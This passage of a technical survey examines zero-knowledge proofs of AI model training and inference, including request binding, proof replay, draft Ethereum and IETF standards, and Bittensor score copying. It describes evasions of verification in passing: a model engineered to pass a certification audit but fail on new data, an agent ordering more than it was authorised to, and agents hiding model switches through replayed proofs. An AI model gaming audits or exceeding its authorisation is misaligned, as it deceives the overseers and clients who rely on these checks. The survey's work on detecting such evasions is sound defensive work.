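Xia and colleagues therefore direct more of the checks to steps with unusual changes in loss or weights. This reduced audit time by 49 and 67 percent compared with purely random selection in two tests with altered learning rates. It increased audit time by 38 percent in a test with skipped updates, which did not stand out in the records.

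*Merging*, which combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, also produces a new commitment. To connect a merged model to its training data, a provider would need a proof of training for each parent and a proof that it combined them as stated. If any of these proofs is missing, the provider can't make that connection for the merged model or any later version, even if it did nothing wrong.

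### Lawful and complete data

An unbroken chain shows that the model came from the committed data, but it doesn't show that the provider had the right to use that data. For example, a provider can commit to stolen medical records.

A proof of training rules out some secret additions to the training data. If the final weights are exactly what the procedure produces from D, no other examples entered the steps that the proof covers. Other data can still have influenced the starting weights. ZKAudit lets the trainer start from a public pre-trained model, whose training data the proof does not cover. D may also contain text or images that another model generated, in which case it would not include that model's training data.

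Labels and signatures provide some evidence about origin. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, the proof can show that training respected a quota for each data source, but not that the list describes the sources and licences correctly. A hospital could sign the scans it supplies, and the trainer could prove that every scan has a valid signature. This would show where the scans came from, but the clinic would still have to trust that the hospital had obtained the patients' consent.

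An audit can also look for particular material in the data. ZKAudit includes a copyright check that compares every training image with a rightsholder's image and proves that none is similar. For the flower photographs it cost $108, or about ten cents per image. The check finds a work only if somebody asks about it and the similarity measure detects the match. It has to use the same C_D as the proof of training, or the provider could submit a cleaned-up dataset for the audit.

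Data preparation is another gap. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that an auditor also needs evidence that the data are genuine and that the trainer converted them correctly into the form the model uses. Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines could not fully verify this stage, and add that a model trained exactly as promised can still be biased. Neither ZKAudit nor ReplayAudit protects against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the dataset before the trainer commits to it. The proof is still valid because training on those examples follows the stated procedure.

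## How is an inference proof tied to one request?

Even if a clinic can trace a model to its training data, it still needs evidence that an answer was computed from the question it asked. In the basic inference statement, that committed weights turn x into y, the request is a single value x. For a language model, x has many parts, and the clinic may have written only some of them.

### The parts of a request

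Suppose a doctor asks a chat assistant whether a radiology report suggests a fracture. The answer can depend on:

- the doctor's text and any attached files;
- the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users often cannot see;
- earlier turns of the conversation, including reasoning that the provider keeps hidden;
- tool results, such as a patient record that the assistant looked up;
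- sampling settings, such as the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less probable;
- the random seed, which decides each draw.

The requester, session and time normally only identify the request, because the model performs the same calculation regardless of who asks or when. They affect the answer only if the service includes them in the calculation, for example by writing today's date into the system prompt.

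The effect of leaving an item out of the statement depends on which of the two groups it belongs to. If the time is missing, someone can reuse the proof later, but the answer it supports is still correct. If the system prompt is missing, the provider can change the prompt and make a valid proof of the changed answer.

The seed can affect which answer the model gives. Suppose the model gives "fracture" a probability of 0.6 and "no fracture" 0.4, and it picks "fracture" whenever a random number u between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. With u = 0.3 the answer is "fracture", and with u = 0.7 it is "no fracture". Both answers have valid proofs, so a provider that can choose u can decide which diagnosis to return. The statement being proved must therefore restrict how the provider obtained u, as well as record its value.

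### ERC-7992's input commitment

Aryaethn's draft standard ERC-7992, whose model record identifies the weights and circuit, represents the whole input by one 32-byte value, the *inputCommitment*. This value is a hash of all private inputs and any public inputs that the application declares. The draft does not list the parts of a language-model request, so each application's designer has to make sure the hash covers the system prompt, the earlier turns and the seed.

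The hash must include a label for its purpose. A nonce is recommended but not required when a result should count once or the model's behaviour is random. Without one, two clinics that send the same test image produce the same commitment.

An optional extension stores verified results, and the draft's replay warning concerns the identifier that this extension gives each result:

inferenceId = H(modelId, inputCommitment, output).

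Without a nonce, two requests with the same model, input and output get the same identifier. A contract that rejects used identifiers would then reject the second clinic's honest request, while a contract that accepts them would also accept a copied proof. A nonce gives each honest request a new identifier, while a copied proof still repeats an old one. According to the draft, the basic verifying function should not store anything, so a contract that must count each proof only once has to keep its own list of used identifiers.

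A nonce also has to come from the right party. The verifying function receives the inputCommitment from its caller and cannot check whether it is the one the clinic expected. The clinic's own contract has to compare the received commitment with the expected one, preferably using a nonce that it issued for this request.

After a successful check, the contract publishes the caller's address with the result. The standard interface does not pass that address to the proof check, so the published record shows who submitted the proof but not whom it was made for. Portal, the sign-on system described earlier, avoids this problem by making the user's wallet address a public input.

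### ERC-8299's three hashes

An input commitment fixes what the model read, which may differ from what the user wrote. Many services pass a user's text through a gateway that removes personal details or rewrites the text before the model sees it. Merlini, in *ERC-8299*, proposes a standard for recording such changes, under the name "What You Read Is What You Execute". Each request produces three hashes:

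a = H(original text)

b = H(address of the rules ‖ a)

c = H(text the model received)

The address in b is calculated from the contents of the rules file, so changing the rules changes the address.

Suppose the doctor writes "Does Ana Ruiz, born 1961, have a fracture?" and the rules delete names and birth dates. Hash a commits to this sentence, b links it to the published rules, and c commits to whatever shortened question the gateway sent to the model. If the gateway changes nothing, it puts a special value in place of the rules' address, and a verifier only has to check that a = c.

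When the gateway changes the text, the hashes do not show that it followed the rules. Hash c is calculated from the final text alone, so a gateway could also replace "fracture" with "tumour" and still publish three well-formed hashes. When a participant in the proposal's discussion thread raised this point, Merlini replied that the first version only records what the gateway committed to, which makes a wrong change "challengeable". Someone who suspects a wrong change can apply the published rules to the original text, hash the result and compare it with c.

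Such a challenge requires the original text, so the doctor or the gateway must have kept a copy. The rules must also give the same result every time, which excludes most gateways that use a language model for the rewriting. Merlini mentions zero-knowledge proofs of the rewriting step as a possible later addition.

None of the three formulas includes a random value, so a dictionary attack on hash a could reveal the patient's name.

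The hashes also can't distinguish between repeated requests. If the doctor sends the same question twice, all three values are the same both times, and only the signed record containing them has a timestamp. Combining this scheme with a proof of inference also requires connecting c to the input in the proof. If the proof's input commitment includes a nonce, it will differ from c, and the prover must show that both were computed from the same text.

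### The IETF inference-chain draft

*Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) adds more of the context. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It concerns AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, often with other agents.

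For each model output, the agent adds an entry to a log. The entry can contain a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation from secure hardware, or references to both. A proof's public inputs are the model fingerprint, the hash of the input and the hash of the output. The rest of the entry contains the agent's name, the time it made the proof and the output's position in a separate content log. The agent signs the entry, and the log stores it under a session identifier.

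The draft defines the fingerprint in three different ways. Its list of terms includes the weights, the architecture and the "inference configuration", its table of fields leaves out the configuration, and its proof statement hashes only the weights. So whether a proof fixes the sampling settings depends on which definition a programmer follows. The proof statement also has no separate place for a random seed.

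Krishnan and colleagues describe replay as attaching an old proof to a new output. Their defence is that the proof contains the input and output hashes and the entry contains a timestamp. This works if the new output is different, because the old proof then has the wrong output hash. It does not work if both requests have the same input and output. Suppose a clinic sends a standard test image at 9:00 and again at 15:00, and gets the same answer each time:

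| Item | 9:00 request | 15:00 request | In the proof's public input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | F | F | Yes |
| Input hash | h₁ | h₁ | Yes |
| Output hash | h₂ | h₂ | Yes |
| Time | 9:00 | 15:00 | No |
| Session | Morning | Afternoon | No |

The agent can put the morning's proof into the afternoon's entry, write the new time and sign, and the entry will pass every check in the draft's verification procedure. An outsider would need the agent's signing key to do this, but the proof is supposed to check the agent itself. If the agent had switched to a cheaper model at noon, and that model gave the same answer on the test image, the old proof would hide the switch.

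Verifiers should reject proofs above a maximum age, but they calculate the age from a timestamp that the agent wrote. Even an accurate timestamp gives only the time of the proof, which the draft allows the agent to make after the answer.

To save computing time, the draft also suggests storing and reusing proofs for common combinations of model and input. If a stored proof keeps its true date, it will eventually exceed the maximum age, but giving it a new date would contradict the draft's definition of the timestamp. A verifier cannot tell such a stored proof from one that hides a change of model.

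A more basic gap is that none of the five steps in the verification procedure compares the input hash with the request. The last step compares only the output hash with the separate log of content. If the answer is a short phrase such as "no fracture", a verifier who followed only these steps would accept a proof about somebody else's scan that led to the same phrase. The missing comparison would be easy to add, because the companion draft that defines the log of content, hosted by the IETF (2026), requires every agent to sign the hashes of both what it received and what it produced.

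Adding the hardware attestation does not prevent the replay. The draft requires the attestation to contain a hash of the input and output hashes, and that hash is the same for both requests. A nonce from the clinic would distinguish the two requests only if both the proof and the attestation covered it.

The draft expired on 19 September 2026, and no successor seems to have appeared. Some of the same people have continued with related work. In June, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) published a new version of another companion draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which describes how to record the agents that a task has passed through.

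*AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) builds on the inference chain but replaces the proof with a digital signature. The agent signs the input hash, output hash, model name, tool name and session identifier together. This ties the session to the answer more firmly than Krishnan and colleagues do, but it loses the proof's evidence about the computation, since an agent can sign a false model name. The draft is also an individual submission and expires on 14 December 2026.

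### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next puts much more of the request inside the proof. Song, an independent researcher and its only author, published the design in November 2026. Despite its name, it is not an Anthropic project.

The provider publishes *model_id*, the commitment described earlier, before any request arrives, which fixes the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The commitment also covers the secret key the service uses to generate random draws, so the provider cannot change the key for one customer. The first version rejects requests with user-chosen sampling settings.

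The client sends a new nonce of at least 128 bits with the request, and the server returns a random 256-bit nonce in the first part of its reply, before the answer begins. The public statement includes both nonces, the request, the visible answer and the session identifier. The client's nonce prevents the provider from presenting an old answer with its old proof.

The random draws depend on the server's nonce, so a client who repeats a nonce gets different draws and cannot use the repetition to work out the model's internal scores. Song made the server's nonce random because a counter would reveal how many requests other customers were making.

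The server's nonce also lets the provider influence the answer to some extent. In the fracture example, a provider that preferred "no fracture" could try different nonces before replying and would need two or three attempts on average to get that answer. Song explicitly leaves this outside the guarantee, because the design is meant to catch providers that save computing power, and repeated attempts use more of it.

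Earlier turns need a different method because the provider may not show the client all of the model's reasoning. After turn i, the provider publishes a value that, slightly simplified, is

Sᵢ = H(model_id, session, i, Sᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(yᵢ), H(hiddenᵢ), rᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the request and answer, hiddenᵢ is the hidden history that later turns need, and rᵢ is a random value that prevents guessing. The client also receives the hidden history in encrypted form and sends it back with the next request. The next proof then shows that the model received exactly this history, so the provider cannot quietly drop the first half of a conversation. The client has to keep the latest Sᵢ that it has checked. Otherwise the provider could return to an earlier point in the conversation or continue it in two different ways.

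The service sends Sᵢ along with the answer, and Sᵢ contains a hash of the answer. To avoid a circular definition, yᵢ includes only the core of the reply, without the values the proof system adds.

If the client runs a tool, the result is part of the client's next request. If the provider runs it, the result stays in the witness, and the provider commits to it before learning which parts of the computation the proof will check. Either way, the proof doesn't show that the result is correct, so it would still be valid if the assistant had retrieved the wrong patient's record.

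FlashProve-Next checks a random selection of the computation, and it offers two ways to choose the selection. In one, the Fiat-Shamir transform chooses 315 checks, and anyone with *model_id*, the request, the answer and the proof can verify them. The other needs only 153 checks but requires the client or an auditor to take part:

1. After the answer ends, the provider sends a hash called C_pre, which is tied to the request and fixes the core of what it will prove.
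2. The client or auditor records C_pre and only then releases an unpredictable seed.
3. The seed selects the checks, and the provider makes the proof.
4. The verifier compares the C_pre and the seed in the proof with the recorded values.

If the provider knew the seed first, it could do those parts of the computation correctly and cheat on the rest. The order of the first two steps prevents this, but the finished proof does not show that order, so someone who receives the proof later has to trust whoever recorded C_pre and the seed.

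Song tested the second method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 12 checks instead of 153. The verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones. The dishonest proofs included cases with a changed system prompt, a changed answer, an old conversation value, and a missing or swapped C_pre or seed.

The client's nonce does not prove that the provider ran the model again, because the provider might have kept a suitable record from an identical earlier request. A long answer from an old record would probably fail, because the new nonces change the random draws. But a one-word answer that the model almost always gives might pass, and this would not be a replay because the provider would generate a new proof from the old record.

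The table compares where the two designs keep each part of a request.

| Part of the request | Inference-chain draft | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| User text | Input hash in the proof | Public statement |
| System prompt | Input hash, if the agent includes it | *model_id* |
| Earlier turns | Input hash, if the agent includes them | Conversation values in the statement |
| Tool results | Input hash, if the agent includes them | Next request, or the witness |
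| Sampling settings | Unclear | *model_id* |
| Random seed | No place for it | Derived from the committed key and the nonces |
| Requester | Access token, outside the proof | No separate field |
| Session | Log, outside the proof | Public statement |
| Time | Signed entry, outside the proof | Only the period in which a key is valid |

FlashProve-Next does not record the requester's name or the exact time. A client that chose the nonce does not need them, because it knows when it sent the request. A later auditor has to rely on the client's records for both.

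### Authorisation and execution

A proof of inference covers nothing after the model's output. If the output is an instruction, such as an order for a drug, the proof does not establish whether the agent was allowed to give it or whether the system carried it out as written.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, address the first question. An agent sends a proof to a *gateway*, which decides whether to permit an action. The public input is

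(id, h_q, h_c, policy, n, t).

Here id identifies the agent, h_q is a hash of the requested action, h_c is a hash of the circumstances, n is a nonce and t is a time. The proof shows that the agent knows the secret behind id and that the action meets the named policy in those circumstances, without revealing the agent's private attributes.

Each value prevents a different misuse of a proof. Without h_q, for example, an agent with permission to order ten vials could use the same proof to order a hundred. The gateway also keeps a list of used nonces, which works only because n is part of the statement.

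The working prototype covers only part of this definition. It includes the agent, the planned actions, the nonce and the time, but has no hash of the circumstances and no public input for the policy version. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list the hash as still open and the policy version input as only partly done.

Even a proof that met the full definition would not show what the agent does after the gateway approves its request. Suppose a hospital's agent requests ten vials, the gateway approves, and the agent then orders a hundred from the supplier. The authorisation proof is still valid, because it concerns the request for ten and was made before the agent placed the order. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that "authorization request binding" and "runtime execution binding" are separate properties, and that the second needs evidence from the moment of execution,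 such as an attestation from trusted hardware.

Delay can cause a similar problem even if the agent is honest. The gateway may approve the order while the hospital is short of the drug, but the agent may not place it until after another delivery has arrived. The action is exactly what the gateway approved, but the circumstances that justified it have changed.

A proof of inference can show that the promised model recommended ten vials, but not that anyone approved the recommendation or that the supplier received an order for ten. A complete account of the purchase would need evidence of all three, with the same description of the order in each.

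In the discussion of Merlini's proposal, a developer who posts as babyblueviper1 suggested such a link by adapting the proposal's three hashes to decisions about an agent's actions. The first hash fixes the proposed action, and the second fixes the reviewer's verdict on it, including conditions such as "approve if the size is halved". The third is the *executed action hash*, which the developer's public ledger already includes.

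The name of the third hash is misleading, because the developer's system hashes the action as it should happen after the reviewer's conditions are applied and links to evidence of the outcome separately. It does this because some details, such as the final price of a trade, do not exist until the action is complete. The agent can therefore commit to the hash before it acts, but someone still has to compare the intended action with records of what the agent did.

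## What would replaying a proof in another deployment allow?

Suppose the second clinic accepts the proof the provider made for the first. The proven statement is true, so any harm comes from something else the clinic infers from the proof. In the usual design, as Gong and colleagues describe it, the verifying program receives nothing that identifies the customer, the provider or the time, so a replayed proof can mislead the clinic about any of these. It can also mislead the clinic about the model or the input if the clinic does not compare the values in the proof with the ones it expects.

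### Five kinds of reuse

| Reuse | False belief | Who is harmed | Missing binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old answer presented as new | The provider ran the promised model for this request | The clinic that is paying for the service or testing it | A nonce from the clinic, inside the statement |
| One customer's proof shown to another | The result is about the second clinic's patient | That patient and the clinic | The request, with a comparison between the proof's input and the scan the clinic sent |
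| One provider's work claimed by another | The provider showing the proof has the model and did the work | Its customers, and the provider that did the work | The provider's identity, compared with whoever submits the proof |
| A retired model version presented as current | The answer comes from the latest version | Patients affected by faults that the new version corrects | The current model commitment, from a source the clinic trusts |
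| A certificate attached to another model | The model in service passed the test or had the stated training | Everyone who relies on the certificate | The same model commitment in the certificate and in the service's proofs |

Replaying a proof made for another customer poses the most direct danger to a patient. If the proof is about another patient's scan that showed no fracture, the clinic that receives it could send home someone with a broken wrist. This can happen only if the clinic accepts a commitment to a scan without checking that the scan is its own. A nonce in the statement would make the old proof fail, but the clinic would still need that check, because the provider could make a new proof about the wrong scan with the right nonce.

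A nonce also does not stop a provider from serving a retired model version, because a provider that kept the old weights can run them today and make a new proof with today's nonce. Song lists serving an older model among realistic ways to cheat. The clinic can detect this only if it knows the current model commitment and requires the proof to match it.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an AI auditing framework that takes this approach. It computes one hash over the compiled circuit, the weights and the lookup tables, and makes that hash a public input to every proof. According to the paper, any change to these files invalidates all earlier proofs, but this holds only if the verifier requires the new hash. Recompiling a model can therefore cause its earlier proofs to be rejected even if the weights stay the same.

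In the paper's main example, a financial institution proves to an auditor that its approved model produced certain credit scores from approved data. The institution could keep making such proofs while using a different model to score its real customers. The paper calls this the *deployment integrity gap*. To address it, the paper suggests hardware attestation of the running service, signed public logs of the models that the service loads, and a chained record of every input and output, with references to the certified model's hash.

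A certificate can mislead about performance even when it is attached to the right model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider can engineer the training data so that a model behaves well only during the audit. In one experiment, which involved no replaying or relabelling, a certified model was over 99 percent accurate on the audit dataset but less than 30 percent accurate on new samples of the same kind. Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of certification, and a protocol that meets it, so that the certified property must also hold on new data.

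### Labels outside the proof

*Proof Validity Is Not Statement Validity* (Espejel) gives the example of a model that inspects photographs of aircraft engines. A proof may show that a network classified a turbine blade as worn. A maintenance record must also show that the approved version of the model classified this aircraft's blade from a photograph taken at this inspection. If those facts appear only in the paperwork, someone can file the proof under another aircraft or describe an old model as the approved one.

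Espejel tested this on a small scale with a verifier modelled on EZKL. Starting from a valid proof, Espejel made seven alterations. They changed:

- the names of the model, the input, the output and the numerical settings;
- the hash of the model file;
- the verifier that the proof was meant for;
- the proof's own public values.

A program that checked only the proof rejected one of the seven changes, the change to the public values. A second program also checked a *statement envelope*, a record that commits to all these facts and a hash of the proof, and it rejected all seven.

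The outcome follows from the design, since no program can detect a change in data it does not read. Espejel stresses that EZKL is not at fault, because its verifier correctly performed the check it was given. The totals also do not show that an envelope outside the proof helps only if the person who changes a label cannot make a new envelope to match. To prevent this, the provider could sign the envelope, or the verifier could already hold the expected values.

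### What replay cannot do

Replay cannot make a false statement verify. If the promised model output "no fracture" for a scan, nobody can use that proof to show that it output "fracture". The output is part of the public input, and the verifying program rejects the proof if anyone changes that output.

An attacker who replays a proof can only use answers the model has already given, on inputs somebody has already sent. To support a particular diagnosis for a new patient, the attacker would need a recorded proof about that patient's exact scan, or a clinic that does not check which scan the proof concerns.

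Copying a proof does not give a company the model. If a company presents a rival's proofs as its own, it cannot produce a proof for a customer's new scan unless it can relay the request to the rival. A customer can therefore learn more by sending a new request with a nonce than by checking old proofs.

These limits assume a sound proof system and a correct circuit.

### Harmless reuse

Reusing a proof is harmless when the new reader only wants to know what its statement establishes. For example, a hundred hospitals can check the same benchmark certificate, because the score does not depend on who reads it or when. Binding the certificate to one hospital would only force the provider to repeat the same compute-intensive proof for each of the others.

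Solberg describes harmless reuse of a proof about a single answer. At temperature zero, Sable's model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer and the same proof, whatever the client's nonce. Solberg concludes that the server may store the proof and resend it whenever somebody repeats the prompt.

That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what the committed model answers, but less so for a clinic that repeats a test image to find out what the provider is running now. So whether a replay is harmless depends on the reader's purpose as well as on the proof.

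At higher temperatures the nonce does matter, because Sable then calculates the random seed from the client's nonce, the model commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. An old proof shows that the answer followed from the old seed, so it does not support an answer to a request with a new nonce.

### Proof copying on Bittensor

The clearest practical case comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for digital tasks such as running AI models. Each of its many subnets has its own task. *Miners* do the work and *validators* score it. According to Bittensor's documentation, the scores determine each miner's share of the subnet's payments. Bittensor calls these scores "weights", but they are unrelated to a model's weights.

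Validators earn more when their scores agree with everyone else's. Inference Labs' *Proof-of-Weights*, a document from the company behind Subnet 2, explains why this encourages copying. Suppose three validators with equal stakes score a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A fourth validator that has tested nothing can submit the average, 0.3, and agree with the group better than two of the honest validators. It saves the cost of hardware and staff, and may earn more than they do. Copying also gives more influence to any mistakes in the copied scores.

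Inference Labs proposes that validators prove they ran the subnet's scoring formula. The subnet's owner converts the formula into a circuit and publishes the verification key. Each validator then submits a proof with its scores. By itself, this would achieve little, because a validator could copy another's proof and scores.

The company therefore made the validator's identity one of the proof's inputs. The document specifies the validator's public key, while the formal proposal, Inference Labs' *BIT-0002* (2024), uses the validator's UID, a number that identifies its place in the subnet. Under the proposal, the blockchain compares the UID in the proof with the key used to submit it, so a proof copied from another validator fails. A clinic would need the same kind of comparison to detect a provider that claims another provider's work.

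The UID shows whose scores the proof supports, but not who computed the proof. Validators may send their data to outside provers, and Inference Labs recommends its own subnet for generating the proofs.

*BIT-0002* also concedes that a dishonest validator could invent input data that produce the scores it wants to copy, and so obtain a valid proof with its own UID. This is fresh proving, which the identity check cannot prevent. Inference Labs suggests combining the proofs with *commit-reveal*, a defence that Bittensor already offers. Validators submit concealed scores and reveal them later, so copiers have only old scores to copy. The delay also keeps miners from learning how well they are doing. To reduce that problem, a validator could immediately prove that a miner ranks between, say, sixth and tenth, and reveal the exact score later.

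The identity check also doesn't show when a proof was made. The proposal describes the scores and the UID as sufficient output for the chain to check, and mentions no block number or date. Unless a subnet's circuit adds one, the chain might accept a validator's own old proof in a later period if the scores were the same.

Inference Labs has tested the circuits, but Bittensor has not adopted the check. The company has used Subnet 2 for testing since June 2024 and has built circuits for subnets 2, 27 and 48. Verifying an EZKL proof from these circuits took 0.1 to 0.7 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. *BIT-0002* reports no trial in which one validator submitted another's proof.

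The financial penalty exists only in simulations. The proposed rule multiplies a validator's scores by

V + (1 − V)(1 − p),

where V is 1 if the validator supplied a valid proof and 0 if it did not, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the subnet's owner chooses. If p is 0.4, scores with a valid proof keep their full influence and scores without one keep 60 percent. When Inference Labs simulated a 40 percent penalty, a copier would have earned more by lending its stake to an honest validator.

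Bittensor would need new settings, a new function for submitting scores and a change to its payment rule to use any of this. *BIT-XXXX* (HudsonGraeme, 2024), the request to add the proposal to Bittensor's collection, was still open in June 2026. In February 2026, one of the project's collaborators wrote that the team might revive it after finishing other work. In March, the same person described plans for a more flexible version of commit-reveal, which could make the proofs less necessary. The proposal lost its number in April. A companion request, *BIT-XXXX EVM Weight Verification* (HudsonGraeme, 2025), would let subnet owners supply their own smart contracts for checking scores and was also open in June.

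Inference Labs was responding to validators who copied scores that had no proofs attached. It anticipated that they would copy proofs too, and designed a defence before the chain accepted any proofs.

### The ERC-8274 digest

A result can also lose its context after a verifier has checked it correctly. *ERC-8274*, a draft Ethereum standard by a developer who posts as JimmyShi22, proposes a common interface for smart contracts that check AI results. The evidence may be a zero-knowledge proof, a hardware attestation or a set of signatures, but applications call the same function in each case. After a check, the contract publishes a *verification digest*, a hash that summarises what it checked. At one stage of the 2026 discussion, the digest was

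D = H(task, agent, input hash, output hash, valid, proof profile, time).

Here "valid" records whether the check succeeded, and the proof profile identifies the kind of evidence and its configuration.

HaoXuan40404 pointed out in the *ERC-8274* discussion that D included neither the blockchain nor the contract's address. Two copies of a verifying contract, on the same chain or different ones, could therefore produce the same digest. Anyone who looked up the original blockchain entry could tell which contract had produced it, but the draft also let applications use the digest on its own as a record for later audits.

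Suppose a clinic's contract pays for scan readings that a particular verifier has approved, and the clinic's auditor later sees only the digest D. A test copy of the verifier on another network would produce the same digest if all the other fields matched, including the time. An accidental match is unlikely, but the auditor could not rule one out from D alone.

JimmyShi22 added two fields to the draft, one identifying the chain and one identifying the contract. On Ethereum, the contract field holds the contract's address. The draft also stopped describing the digest as unique. Two checks with the same data that fail in the same block still produce the same digest, so an application that needs to identify one event must also cite that event's blockchain entry. Participants then discussed how to encode the new fields, since different blockchains could otherwise use the same bytes to mean different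 things.

The new fields identify the contract that made the check, but they do not tie the proof to that contract. In the first version of the draft, the checking function takes an input hash, an output hash, some additional data and the proof. If the proven statement does not specify a deployment, the same proof can pass in two contracts, and each will publish an accurate digest. If a proof should count in only one contract, its statement needs to include the chain and contract address.

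### The record of incidents

Nobody seems to have publicly documented a loss caused by replaying a proof about an AI model. The record consists of design warnings, small experiments and fixes.

Krishnan and colleagues mention replay in their inference-chain draft, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* lists "stale proof replay" among its threats. The latter counters replay by binding every public input, which helps only if at least one input differs between the old request and the new one. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed records of language-model requests, uses no zero-knowledge proofs but faces the same problem. It encourages clients to send nonces, which help detect replay and stop outsiders from guessing short requests from their hashes. Nonces are optional so that existing software will keep working.

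The lack of reported losses is weak evidence that replay is rare or harmless. There has been little to attack, since none of the four large vendors Ansari examined sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference. A successful replay would also be hard to notice, because the proof would pass every check the victim makes.

The closest case to a live failure came to light in September 2026, in test contracts for ERC-8354, a related draft on proofs that an AI agent's action complies with a confidential policy. Each approval is supposed to expire at a set time. The draft's developer had added the expiry time to the circuits' public inputs, but the contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, still used the old verification keys, so the same proof passed with any expiry time the submitter chose.

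The developer babyblueviper1 confirmed the mismatch by searching the deployed code for the new key's hash, and described the result in the *ERC-8274* discussion. The developer had earlier checked that the contracts matched their published source and declared the right interface, and both checks had passed. A corrected version was ready but apparently not yet deployed, and nobody reported a loss.

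## How do proof size and computing cost change the comparison with other systems?

Putting a nonce in the statement forces the provider to make a new proof for every request. This hardly matters for Zairn, the location app, where a new proof takes 76 milliseconds. Proofs about language models usually take minutes, so providers have a much stronger reason to avoid making new ones.

The computation needed for such a proof has three parts: adding the context value, tying the calculation to the committed weights, and proving the calculation itself. Only the last two grow with the size of the model.

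### Adding a context value

A context digest is about 32 bytes, however large the model is. The verifier usually computes it outside the circuit, so the proof only has to include one more number.

In Sable, the random seed depends on the client's nonce, so Solberg could measure something close to the overhead of binding a proof to a request. Using that seed to sample tokens, instead of always choosing the most likely one, added 304 table lookups to a proof that already had about 108 billion. The proof grew by 0.08 MiB, and any change in proving time was too small to detect.

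Binding takes more computation if the circuit has to hash the request, for example to keep a patient's scan private. That computation then grows with the length of the request, but not with the number of weights.

### Committing to the weights

The provider computes its model commitment once, before the service starts. Every proof then takes extra computation to show that the calculation used the committed weights.

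FlashProve takes 2,324 seconds to commit to its model of about 400 billion weights. According to Solberg, that commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. At 24 requests per batch, that limit is about 16.5 million requests, or 0.14 milliseconds of commitment time per request.

But the limit does affect binding. When the provider publishes a new commitment to the same weights, a clinic that pinned the old one will reject the new proofs until it approves the new commitment.

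The second cost depends on how the proof refers to the commitment. The simplest method recomputes a hash of the weights inside the circuit, which roughly doubled the work for the image classifiers described earlier. Hashing every weight takes many equations, and Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artemis* that this step comes to take most of the proving time as the committed data grow.

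A polynomial commitment avoids the hash, but it's hard to use with many existing proof systems. They reorder and mix the secret values internally, so their own commitments don't line up with one that the provider published beforehand. Artemis gets around this by comparing values instead of commitments:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a polynomial f whose coefficients are the weights.
2. For each proof, it first fixes the weights that it used in the circuit.
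3. The verifier, or a Fiat-Shamir hash, then picks a random number r.
4. The circuit computes f(r) from the weights it used.
5. The provider opens the published commitment at r, and the verifier checks that the two values agree.

For the weights 3, 1 and 4 and r = 2, the circuit computes (4 · 2 + 1) · 2 + 3 = 21. If the provider had used 5 instead of 4, the result would be 25 and the check would fail. Each additional weight adds one multiplication and one addition. The computation still grows with the size of the model, but much more slowly than with a hash.

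The value f(r) reveals a little about the weights, so Artemis needs a type of commitment that lets the prover mask that value. Lycklama and colleagues found several systems that use similar shortcuts without adequate masking. In one of these systems, a biobank would commit to human genetic data and reuse the commitment in many studies, which could eventually reveal the whole dataset.

Some provers for large models build polynomial commitments into the proof system from the start. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed the opening of these commitments in proofs of fine-tuning. Opening the commitment to the weights took about 11.5 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 12.4 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times hardly changed when the text grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, but the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6.2 to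 54.6 seconds for the smaller model.

### Proving the calculation

The third cost is usually the largest, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. Many proof systems also use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI hardware is built for 8 or 16 bits. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the program handles one layer at a time.

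Proving time grows faster than text length. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove a single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones in the same text, so one long text requires more comparisons than four short ones.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* estimates that proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic directly could take over 1,200 times as long as proving an integer version. However, once a model uses integers, rounding more coarsely to make them shorter does not reduce proving time in proportion.

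The table below gives measurements published in 2026. zkLLM (2024) and zkGPT (2025) are older proof systems for language models. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives the zkGPT figure, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the zkLLM figure for a whole model. Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve and a single layer of zkLLM. Song measured FlashProve-Next, and Solberg gives the figures for FlashProve and Sable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

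| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 | 192-core server | 147.7 s | – | – |
| zkLLM, whole model | Llama-2-7B | – | RTX 3090 | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| zkLLM, one of 32 layers | Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | A100, 40 GB | 33.6 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | 64 | A100, 80 GB | 270 s | 12.7 MB | 2.8 s |
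| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | 1,024 | A100, 80 GB | 1,278 s | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s |
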